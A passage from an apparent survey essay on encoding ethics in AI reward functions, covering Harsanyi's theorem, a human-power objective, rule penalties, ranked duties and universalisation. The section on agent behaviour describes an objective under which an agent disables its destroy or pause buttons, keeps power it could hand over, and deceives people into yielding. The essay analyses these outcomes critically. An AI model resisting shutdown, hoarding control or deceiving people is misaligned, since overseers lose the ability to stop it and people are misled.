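1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
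2. The overall ranking of lotteries, by how good they are all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown what the first two premises imply. If a ranking obeys the axioms, one can give each outcome a number so that a lottery ranks higher exactly when the probability-weighted average of its numbers is higher. These numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the overall utility *v* must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities $v_i$, with positive weights $a_i$ and a constant *b*:

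$$v = \sum_i a_i v_i + b$$

To see why, suppose Ann has utility 1 and Bob has 0 in outcome X, the reverse holds in Y, and both have 0.5 in Z. A coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so it is as good as Z for each of them. The Pareto principle then implies that the toss is as good as Z overall. Under expected utility theory, the toss is worth the average of X and Y, so Z must also be worth that average, with no bonus for equality. A formula that adds the square roots of their utilities violates the Pareto principle. It scores Z at 1.41 and the toss at 1, so it ranks Z higher although Z is better for nobody.

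The general proof has the same two steps. First, the Pareto principle implies that the overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. Second, mixing two lotteries mixes everyone's expected utility and the overall value in the same proportions, so the overall value must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) divides the debate that followed into disputes about the theorem's ethical meaning and disputes about equity. On equity, an egalitarian can reply that the coin toss in the example is certain to leave either Ann or Bob with nothing, which is a reason to prefer Z and reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the second premise. If X and Y are equally good overall, expected utility theory makes the toss no better than choosing X, even though the toss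 gives Bob a fair chance. The Pareto principle also defers to people's probability estimates when their own preferences define what is good for them. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people have authority over their tastes but not over matters of fact.

Relaxing the premises slightly does not help an egalitarian much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the overall ranking violates the Pareto principle only a little, that ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

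### Whether Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. VNM utilities describe how a person ranks lotteries, and the theorem does not show that they measure how well off the person is.

Suppose Ann's welfare would be 0, 25 or 100 in three outcomes, and the middle outcome is as good for her as a coin toss between the other two. Her VNM utilities could then be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of her welfare. If everyone is as cautious as Ann and has equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is the sum of the square roots of people's welfare. This is the prioritarian formula from the previous section, which ranks B above A, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare favours A.

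John Weymark added that even the sum is partly a convention. Replacing each utility *v* with $e^v$ gives numbers that rank outcomes the same way, but the overall formula becomes a product. "Equal weights" also means nothing until someone compares Ann's units with Bob's. Greaves accepts this last criticism and concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a formal reply to Sen. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare and has no view yet about risk. They assume this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of VNM utilities, and for riskless outcomes it also follows the sum of welfare. If people's welfare can vary independently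 enough, two sums can give the same ranking only if their terms are the same apart from scale and a constant, so welfare is a VNM utility. Therefore, anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. If Ann and Bob are both cautious in the way described, a utilitarian ranks welfare levels of (100, 0) and (0, 100) equally, and both above (25, 25). The VNM utilities are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), so any weighted sum that ranks the first two equally ranks all three equally. No extension exists in this case, so the utilitarian has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would dismiss these premises as irrelevant to utilitarian ethics, but they consider it a much more serious option to reject them on their merits,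 as Diamond did. Their result therefore leaves Sen's case open to a utilitarian who rejects a premise on its merits.

Others have replied to Sen with measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent quantities. In one such reply, Broome and Mathias Risse point to a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark had ignored. Weymark (2005) concedes this in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, but does not think their reply makes the normative case.

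Greaves argues that the question was never precise. Whether one cubic package is twice as big as another depends on whether "big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Before decision theory, according to Greaves, "well-being" was indeterminate in a similar way. People could say which of two lives was better, but their use of the word didn't determine how much better. On this view, the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because Harsanyi was free to make the word more precise by tying it to VNM utility.

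This may settle whether Harsanyi can rightly use the word "utilitarian", but it is less useful to a designer, who usually gets welfare numbers from sources other than lotteries. The drone rewards in the previous section, for example, came from survival curves and damage estimates. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add such numbers only if they match how good various gambles are for the people affected.

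### Power instead of welfare

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use axioms to derive a complete objective for an AI agent. The objective measures people's power, meaning their capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, an idea that comes from Sen's "capability approach" to welfare. They avoid using preferences partly because people's goals change and behaviour does not reveal them reliably. The agent needs only a model of how the world works and of how people would act if they had various goals, so it never guesses what anyone actually wants.

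The derivation starts with one person *h* and one goal *g*, which is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The axioms say that the capability to attain the goal is 1 if the goal is attained already and 0 exactly when it is out of reach. Otherwise it depends only on the capabilities the person may have at the next step and their probabilities. An independence axiom like the one in expected utility theory implies that capability is some function of an average, but many functions would do. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one, because "it seems more honest to make a pragmatic choice" than to invent axioms for the purpose. Capability is then 1 if *s* is in *g*, and otherwise

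$$C_h^{g}(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor. (If the world ends with the goal unattained, capability is 0.) In words, capability is the discounted probability of attaining the goal, including any mistakes the person is likely to make. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, an 80% chance of attaining a goal in three steps gives a capability of 0.78.

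The next step combines a person's capabilities for all possible goals into one number, the person's power:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

An independence axiom produces the sum, as in Debreu's theorem. The exponent ζ (zeta) comes from two other axioms: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, and delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives a person more power. The logarithm comes from an axiom that a person's total power in two unrelated situations is the sum of their power in each.

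Power is measured in bits. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for two goals and 3 bits for eight. Suppose instead that someone can only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of goals. Each of the four goals then has a capability of 0.5, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits. With ζ = 1, which the axioms exclude, this person would have 1 bit, as much as someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty.

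Because capabilities always lie between 0 and 1, this approach avoids some of the difficulty of comparing welfare between people. But the result depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the list contains one goal of having a job and 50 goals of standing on particular paving stones. Someone who can reach every stone but cannot get a job has 5.6 bits, while someone who can get a job but cannot walk has 0. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest making every state of the world model a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world. The measure also leaves out anything that does not affect what people can do, such as a headache that leaves someone's abilities intact.

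### From one person to a population

The formula for the power of a whole population is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0$$

Anonymity and independence again lead to a sum. A "disempowerment focus" axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person change nothing. The exponential form follows from delay invariance and either of two axioms against inequality. Under the first, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it does not reverse their positions. Under the second, no gain to one person can offset certain losses to another who started with equal power. The result is the same family of curves that Blackorby and Bossert described for welfare, with ξ (xi) as the degree of inequality aversion.

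Suppose ξ = 2 and four people have one bit each. Each contributes $2^{-2}$ = 1/4 to the sum, so the sum is 1 and *P* is 0. If one of them loses that last bit of choice, that person's contribution rises to 1. However much power the other three gain, their contributions shrink but never reach zero, so the sum stays above 1 and *P* stays below 0. In general, gains by up to $2^\xi - 1$ others who start with one bit each cannot make up for one person's loss of their last bit.

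With four others, the protection fails because the sum starts at 1.25, so the trade becomes an improvement once each of the four has more than 2 bits. With a million others, a gain of about two millionths of a bit each is enough. Heitzig and Potham admit that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. This aversion is strict in a household but offers almost no protection in a country, where ξ would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last choice against a million others.

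Focusing on disempowerment makes every birth count as a loss, however capable the child will be. If adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and less power is always worse, then adding anyone with limited power lowers *P*. People who die have to stay in the sum with no power, because otherwise their deaths would count as gains. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large settings, but this problem already arises with two people.

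### Time and uncertainty

The last step combines power over all future times *u* and all the ways the future might go:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the agent's discount factor, η (eta) sets how much it avoids uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) sets how much it avoids uncertainty. Under the "impatience" axiom, having more power earlier is better, so $\gamma_r$ must be below 1. Many philosophers would dispute this axiom if the later power belongs to future generations.

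If ρ = 1, the formula becomes an ordinary reward function. The reward in each state is $-2^{-\eta P(s)}$, a penalty for lack of power, and the state value is $-2^{-L(s)}$. Since the reward is always negative, histories that end sooner score better if power is otherwise the same. To prevent this, a designer would have to make all histories in the model equally long.

The agent chooses better actions with higher probability, rather than always taking the best one. A parameter β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 5, an action that is one bit better than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximising it fully could push those aspects to bad extremes.

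### The choices that the axioms leave open

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a predecessor of this work, used nearly the same formulas with fewer formal axioms and tested them in a simulation. Together, the two versions show how much the designer still has to decide.

| Choice | What the axioms require | How Heitzig and Potham decide |
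|---|---|---|
| Form of the capability formula | A function of an average | The simplest form |
| Preference for reliability, ζ | Above 1 | 2, because it makes the scale symmetrical |
| Inequality aversion, ξ | Above 0 | 1 in the 2025 version, so that one other person's gain cannot outweigh the loss of a last choice; open in 2026 |
| Aversion to uneven power over time, η | Positive, negative or zero | Positive, because they want the agent to even power out; 1.1 in the simulation |
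| Aversion to uncertainty, ρ | Positive, negative or zero | Positive, because they want the agent to reduce uncertainty; 1 allows step-by-step calculation |
| Discount factors | Between 0 and 1 | 0.99 in the simulation |
| Degree of maximisation, β | No axiom | Finite, as a precaution; 5 in the simulation |

The argument for ζ = 2 is weak. A person who controls which of *k* outcomes happens has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If chance decides among them with equal probability, the person has $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits. Heitzig and Potham find it natural for these two values to be equally far from zero, which requires ζ = 2. But the 2026 version also requires every state to belong to some possible goal, so that everyone always has at least one goal attained and nobody's power can be negative. The chance case that supports ζ = 2 therefore cannot occur under their requirements.

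The order of the steps is a less visible choice. Suppose one person has 2 bits today and another has 0, and they swap places tomorrow. Compare this with a world where the same person has 2 bits on both days and the other has none. The formula combines people first and days second, so each day looks the same in both worlds and the two score equally whatever the parameters. If it combined each person's days first, taking turns would score better for many settings, including ξ = 2 and η = ρ = 1. Heitzig and Potham describe this alternative and explain that they chose their order mostly for pragmatic reasons, such as getting a measure of the present generation's power. But whether it matters that the same person is always powerless is a fairly important moral question.

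### How the agent would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an agent would do in several small models. In one, a person orders the agent to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The agent can commit to acting only after *k* matching answers in a row, including the original order, and starts again if the answers differ. Later results count for slightly less, because the person's discount factor is 0.99. The person's capability to get what they want is 0.891 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the agent asks for one. The 2025 version reported two confirmations for the same numbers, because its formula left out the delay in the first round. An agent that maximised "empowerment" in an older sense, the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states, would not ask at all, because that measure does not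 account for human mistakes.

The agent also limits how many options it offers, because people choose less reliably from long menus. The best number is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $e^{\beta_h}$ is how many times more likely a person is to pick the option they want than any particular other option. If this ratio is 20 and ζ = 2, the agent offers 19 options. The person then picks the one they want only 53% of the time, compared with 83% on a menu of five. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but it does not seem to achieve that if people choose wrongly almost half the time. Setting ζ = 1.5 would double the length of the menu, so the doubtful argument for ζ = 2 matters in practice.

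Other results are more clearly welcome. The agent makes binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It tends to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. It also usually divides resources equally, but this depends on how resources turn into power. If power in bits is the square of a person's share, an equal split gives two people 0.25 bits each, while giving everything to one of them produces 1 bit and 0 bits. With ξ = 1, the sum the agent minimises is 1.68 for the equal split and 1.5 for the unequal one, so it gives everything to one person despite its inequality aversion.

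The agent can also be paternalistic. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. For a person who can attain about 100 goals while awake, the agent hands over the pill only if the chance that they will take it at any step is below about one in a million.

The agent usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it. A working pause or destroy button increases a person's power by giving them another option, but pressing it takes away the agent's help, either temporarily or permanently. In one 2025 example, a person can attain 100 goals with the agent's help and has a 1% chance per step of pressing each working button. The agent disables both buttons only if the person could attain no more than about one goal without it. Otherwise, it disables only the destroy button. It would leave both working if the chance of pressing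 "destroy" were 0.1% and the person could attain at least 92 goals alone.

The agent relies on its own estimate of how useful it is, which makes these results less reassuring. If it overestimates its usefulness, it will be too reluctant to let people stop it. In the 2026 version, it also disables the pause button if it expects people to use it too often. In one simulated case, the threshold was about a 1 in 11 chance of a pause per step. People who distrust the agent are likely to want to pause it often, so they are the most likely to lose the button.

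The objective may also lead to other unwelcome behaviours, such as the agent gaining more power than it passes on. In one example, the agent opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world, but only it can read the labels on most of them. It hands over the switches whose labels others can read and keeps the rest, because handing those over would delay opening the next box.

The agent may also deceive people. Suppose two people each decide whether to insist or yield. If both yield, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one insists, the chances are 1 for that person and 1/3 for the other, and if both insist, they are 1/6 each. Someone who expects the other to insist does best to yield, so the agent makes each believe that the other will insist, and both yield. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lowers the sum to be minimised from 10 to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham suggest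 that a penalty for false beliefs about others might prevent this, but also that the better outcome might justify the deception. An axiom about honesty would have excluded the deception, but they do not include one.

The two papers contain only one experiment, and it is small. In the 2025 version, a simulated person and a robot shared a grid of squares, and a door that the person could not unlock blocked the way to a green target square. The robot did not know about the target and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how a person would move towards each possible goal, then learned by trial and error which of its actions increased the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

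The agent's most impressive behavior is moving aside, because nobody rewarded it directly. But the task was unlikely to expose flaws in the objective. Opening the door helps with any goal on the other side, so an agent that knew the person's actual goal would have done the same. With only one person on the grid, the experiment also could not test the axioms about inequality between people.

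## Expressing duties, priorities and virtues as rewards

Heitzig and Potham's objective contains no penalty for deceiving people. Welfare formulas lack one too, since they score only how well off people end up. A designer who thinks deception is wrong in itself has to add something, such as a penalty for breaking rules, a ranking of duties, a term for what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or a reward for good character.

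### Penalties for breaking a rule

The simplest way to encode a duty is to subtract points whenever the agent violates it. An agent that loses 1,000 points for each lie will lie only if lying gains it more than 1,000. A large enough gain can outweigh any penalty. Even an unlikely gain can be enough, because a 1% chance of 200,000 points is worth 2,000.

Many people would accept this. Someone who thinks that one may lie to save a life but not to save an hour, a view philosophers call threshold deontology, needs a penalty for lying that is greater than the value of an hour and less than the value of a life. A finite penalty is a defect only if the designer takes the duty to be absolute.

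Discounting can also weaken a penalty. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can collect 10 points now by making a promise, but will break it 20 steps later and lose 50 points. After discounting, the penalty is worth only about 6 points now, so the agent makes the promise.

An infinite penalty would rule out such trades. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes restating an absolute ban on lying this way, with each agent assigning infinite disvalue to its own lies. But infinite penalties work badly under risk. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss, so an agent with an infinite penalty for killing could never drive a car. If every option carries some risk of killing, every option scores minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing.

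Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, instead calculate a finite weight that is large enough for a given environment. They represent a moral value, such as civility, by a set of norms and a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The agent's reward is

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

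Here $R_0$ is the reward for the agent's own task, $R_N$ is −1 for every norm it breaks, $R_E$ is the rating of any praiseworthy action it takes, and *w* is the ethical weight.

Their example is a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's way to its destination. The agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step until then. Hitting the other agent breaks a norm, and using the bin earns a rating of 1. Three policies are each optimal for some weight:

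| Policy | Value for the agent's own task | Ethical value | Optimal when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Never throw it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

To find the weight, the algorithm first computes all the policies that are optimal for some *w*. It then takes the two with the highest ethical value and calculates the weight above which the more ethical one has the higher total value. Here, 0.59 + 0.24*w* is greater than 1.43 + 0.12*w* when *w* is above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set *w* to 7.1, and the agent learned to use the bin. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), Rodríguez Soto applied the same method to a conversational agent that had to ask survey questions respectfully while collecting as much information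 as possible.

A sufficient weight provably exists in any finite environment where at least one policy breaks no norms and also earns the most praise possible, but the weight is specific to that environment. If someone multiplied the agent's task rewards by 10, the thresholds would rise to 52 and 70, and an agent with a weight of 7.1 would go back to throwing garbage at people. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that meets situations its designer did not model.

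The method also treats all norms as equally serious. Breaking any of them subtracts 1 point, so a norm against killing would count the same as a norm against throwing garbage. The ratings could distinguish between the two, but the reward includes only positive ratings.

Acts that are good but not obligatory, such as giving to charity, pose another problem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduce the ratings to represent these acts. They define ethical behaviour as always doing the most praiseworthy thing, which in effect makes charity a duty. Under this definition, the second policy in the table does not count as ethical, even though it breaks no norm. They acknowledge that the definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for the guarantee.

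### Ranking duties by priority

If some duties matter more than others, a designer can give them lexical priority, so that no gain on a lower duty makes up for a loss on a higher one. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, turn such a ranking into a single number. They call an ordered list of norms a morality chain. Each norm gets a score $M_i$ from 0 to 1 for how well a policy complies with it, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The other weights follow from the bottom up:

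$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big), \qquad w_k = 1$$

Here *k* is the number of norms, and β, the resolution, is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant.

With β = 1, three norms get weights of 4, 2 and 1. A policy that complies only with the top norm gets 4 points, and one that complies only with the other two gets 3, so the ranking holds. But it holds only if each norm is either fully kept or fully broken. A policy that keeps the top norm half the time and the others always would get 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, more than the policy that always keeps the top norm but breaks the others. With β = 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1, which makes it much harder to make up for breaking the top norm by keeping the lower one.

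Rosen and colleagues illustrate this with a trolley case in which five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it turns a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. One norm prohibits harming a person directly, and the other requires as few deaths as possible. With weights of 200 and 1, the scores are as follows:

| Option | Deaths | Score if avoiding direct harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
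|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Turn the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both rankings give the intended verdict. But in the first, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002 points, so an outcome with avoidable deaths may still score close to 1.

Complying with the lower norm can justify some risk of violating the higher one, so this isn't strict lexical priority, despite the name. With weights of 200 and 1, full compliance with the lower norm justifies a risk of up to 0.5%. With β = 1, the weights would be 2 and 1, and the acceptable risk would be 50%. Allowing this trade-off is arguably an advantage, because strict priority leads to the same paralysis as an infinite penalty. But it makes choosing β a moral decision about risk rather than a technical one.

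Long chains of norms cause a numerical problem. With six norms and β = 0.01, the top weight is about 21 billion, so the lowest norm is unlikely to affect what a learning algorithm learns.

MoralityGym is a set of 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. An agent has to reach a goal and can pull levers or push people, animals and robots along the way. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 per step and loses 100 if it gets hurt. A separate moral cost records violations of the chain's norms. Rosen and colleagues used four chains. The "utility" chain puts minimising harm to humans first, then animals, then robots. For each kind of victim, the "dual-process" chain adds a higher-ranked norm against harming them directly. The other two chains add a norm about harm to the agent itself.

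They compared a random agent with four kinds of trained agent. One learned only from the task reward, using a standard algorithm called PPO, and another also had the moral cost subtracted from its reward. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, maximised the task reward subject to a limit on the moral cost. These are some of the scores:

| Scenario and chain | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Moral cost subtracted | Random |
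|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch case, utility | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Seven-switch case, utility | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Standard push case, dual-process | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 | 0.508 |
| Push, switch or sacrifice oneself, dual-process with agent harm | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

Subtracting the moral cost from the reward did best in all 14 combinations of scenario and chain that Rosen and colleagues report. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than acting at random in 13 of them. Subtraction is the simplest method, and it may have done best because these worlds are small, which makes it easy to find a large enough penalty.

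The last row shows that a high score can mean little. Rosen and colleagues call 0.996 near-perfect, but the random agent scored 0.955, probably because it seldom manages to push anyone and the norm against direct harm has most of the weight. The moral cost also has a loophole, because it penalizes an agent for breaking a norm against a type of act only the first time in each episode. Once the agent has pushed one person, pushing a second adds no penalty under that norm.

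Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two duties are equally strong. The utility chain also gives any harm to a human priority over the death of any number of animals, which few people would accept if the harm were only a bruise. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same weights to language models in *CORDA*.

### Universalisation

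Universalisation, an idea associated with Immanuel Kant, means judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same position acted the same way. In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned it into a utility function for a type of person they called *homo moralis*. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, describe this type as balancing self-interest against Kantian concerns. The utility of choosing *x* when the other player chooses *y* is

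$$u(x, y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

In this formula, π is the player's own payoff (not a policy), and κ is a number from 0 to 1. The first term is what the player actually gets, and the second is what they would get if the other player made the same choice. With κ = 0 the player is purely selfish, and with κ = 1 they consider only the universalised payoff.

With the payoffs from the first section, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

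| Choice | Utility if the other cooperates | Utility if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 1(1 − κ) + 3κ = 1 + 2κ |
| Defect | 4(1 − κ) + 2κ = 4 − 2κ | 2(1 − κ) + 2κ = 2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 4 − 2κ, which means κ > 1/2. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 1 + 2κ > 2, which gives the same condition. So when κ > 1/2, cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

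Other payoffs can produce behaviour that is hard to justify with any moral principle. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and κ is 0.4. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 3.4 and cooperating 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1. A player who has to pick one of the two moves will therefore defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors.

The formula doesn't require any concern for the other player, but someone who follows it may act just as an altruist would. With the original payoffs, an altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight of α also cooperates once α exceeds one half. To estimate κ from people's choices, economists therefore need games in which the two motives lead to different actions.

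When people have different roles, it is less clear what "acting the same way" means. A common solution, which Lu and colleagues also use, is to give each player an equal chance of getting either role and treat a strategy as a plan for both. Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other person 5. If everyone helps when they can, each person expects ½ × (−1) + ½ × 5 = 2 points, and if nobody helps, each gets 0. Helping is then best for anyone with κ above 0.2.

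Universalisation also works badly when people need to do different things. Suppose two people meet at a narrow door, and each gets 1 point if one goes first and the other waits, but nothing if both go or both wait. Universalising either choice gives no points, so a player with κ = 1 does best to toss a coin, even if the other person is clearly waiting. The problem disappears if "go if the other person waits" is an available strategy, so the result depends on how the designer describes the strategies.

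Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, formalise universalisation as a logical test rather than a payoff. They evaluate an action plan, which consists of an action *A* and the reasons *C* that the agent takes to justify it. A plan passes their generalisation test if

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

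In words, agent *a* can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s reasons still apply and *a* still acts on them.

Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would improve their security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. An ambulance driver's plan to use the siren on every trip, just to arrive sooner, also fails if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did this. A survey could help answer whether they would. Kim and colleagues hold that data about people should be used in this way, to check whether a plan meets an ethical condition, because the condition itself cannot come from what people do or approve of.

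The verdict depends on the stated reasons. For example, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might defect because defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. This remains true if everyone defects, so the plan passes. If the player's reason is to get 4 points, the plan fails, because universal defection gives everyone 2. Kim and colleagues require the stated reasons to be the most general ones that the agent considers sufficient. This works only if the agent has definite reasons, and a policy that a network learned by trial and error may have none.

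They also propose an autonomy test. Without informed consent, an agent should not adopt a plan that it must rationally believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plan. The test allows some coercion. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no cars are coming, and starts to cross without noticing a car. Pulling the pedestrian back does not violate their autonomy, because their plan was to cross only if the road was clear.

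In another of their cases, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Braking might cause a collision, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because it is possible, "even if … improbable", that nobody in the second car gets hurt. Their reasoning ignores how likely the collision is. If the second vehicle were a minibus and braking had a 95% chance of killing five people in it, it would still require the driver to brake.

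Their third principle is to maximise total utility, but only among plans that pass the other two tests. This would rule out defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always adds 1 point to the total. Someone building an agent could use the two tests to remove actions and an ordinary reward function to choose among the rest. If no action passes both tests, the agent needs some other rule.

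### Virtues as rewards

The obvious way to encode a virtue, giving the agent points for acts that express it, can encourage the wrong behavior. The kindness bonus in the first section worked like a penalty for unkindness, but the two differ if the agent can affect how many occasions for kindness arise. The bonus then gives it a reason to put people in need so that it can help them, while the penalty gives it a reason to avoid people, and neither is kind. The points for binning garbage have the same flaw as the bonus, since an agent that could take the garbage back out of the bin might collect them repeatedly.

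In their December 2025 critique, Ghasemi and Crowley object more generally to combining several moral considerations into one reward. These considerations usually have no common scale, so the result depends on the units, and a single score makes reward hacking more likely. They suggest keeping a separate reward for each virtue and reporting the trade-offs.

One method they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, represents a virtue as a pattern of behaviour. The designer writes a "virtue prior" $\pi_0$, a policy that specifies how often a virtuous agent would take each action. The learner then maximises

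$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where *L* is the mean squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the prior's, and λ sets how much this difference matters. In a test based on *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, agents acted honestly more often as λ increased, and approached the prior's rate of honesty when λ was large.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can be honest or dishonest, dishonesty earns *g* extra points, and the prior gives honesty a probability of 90%. The best probability of honesty is then 0.9 − *g*/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With *g* = 1, it is 40% for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 5. But if λ stays at 5 and *g* rises to 9, the agent is never honest. Ghasemi and Crowley hope that this method will produce traits that remain stable when incentives change, but a large enough reward can override such a trait, just as it can override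 a rule with a finite penalty. And as long as dishonesty earns more than honesty, no value of λ makes the agent more honest than the prior.

Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that good values for λ and the prior are hard to choose, and that the test used a single agent in a very simple setting. They also sketch a system that first filters out forbidden actions and then chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one according to the context. They have not built it, and they leave open whether it could avoid ultimately reducing everything to a single reward. It seems unable to avoid this if, as they propose, it chooses between the two policies by maximising some measure of long-term cooperation.

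### Restating duties as values to maximise

Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether every moral theory can be restated as the maximisation of some value, which they call consequentialising. James Dreier, who helped to develop the idea, suggested counting whatever features of an act are morally relevant under a theory among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes lexical priority over everything else.

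The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes three motives for restating moral theories in consequentialist terms. Some philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, find it compelling that one may always bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer, and want to keep this idea without utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts. Dreier instead argues that the restated theory is the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. Others have a practical motive. Seth Lazar, for example, restates a theory of duties so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies under uncertainty. Designers of reward functions have much the same motive as Lazar, and they don't need to believe that promises matter because of their consequences.

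One general way to express a moral theory as a reward function is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The function then matches the theory's verdicts only because it copies them, so the match is no more evidence for the function than a match with ratings is for a function fitted to those ratings. Critics also object that the restated theory gives the wrong explanation of why acts are wrong. Someone who was lied to would probably not say that the lie was wrong because it led to an outcome low in the liar's ranking.

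#### Whose promises count

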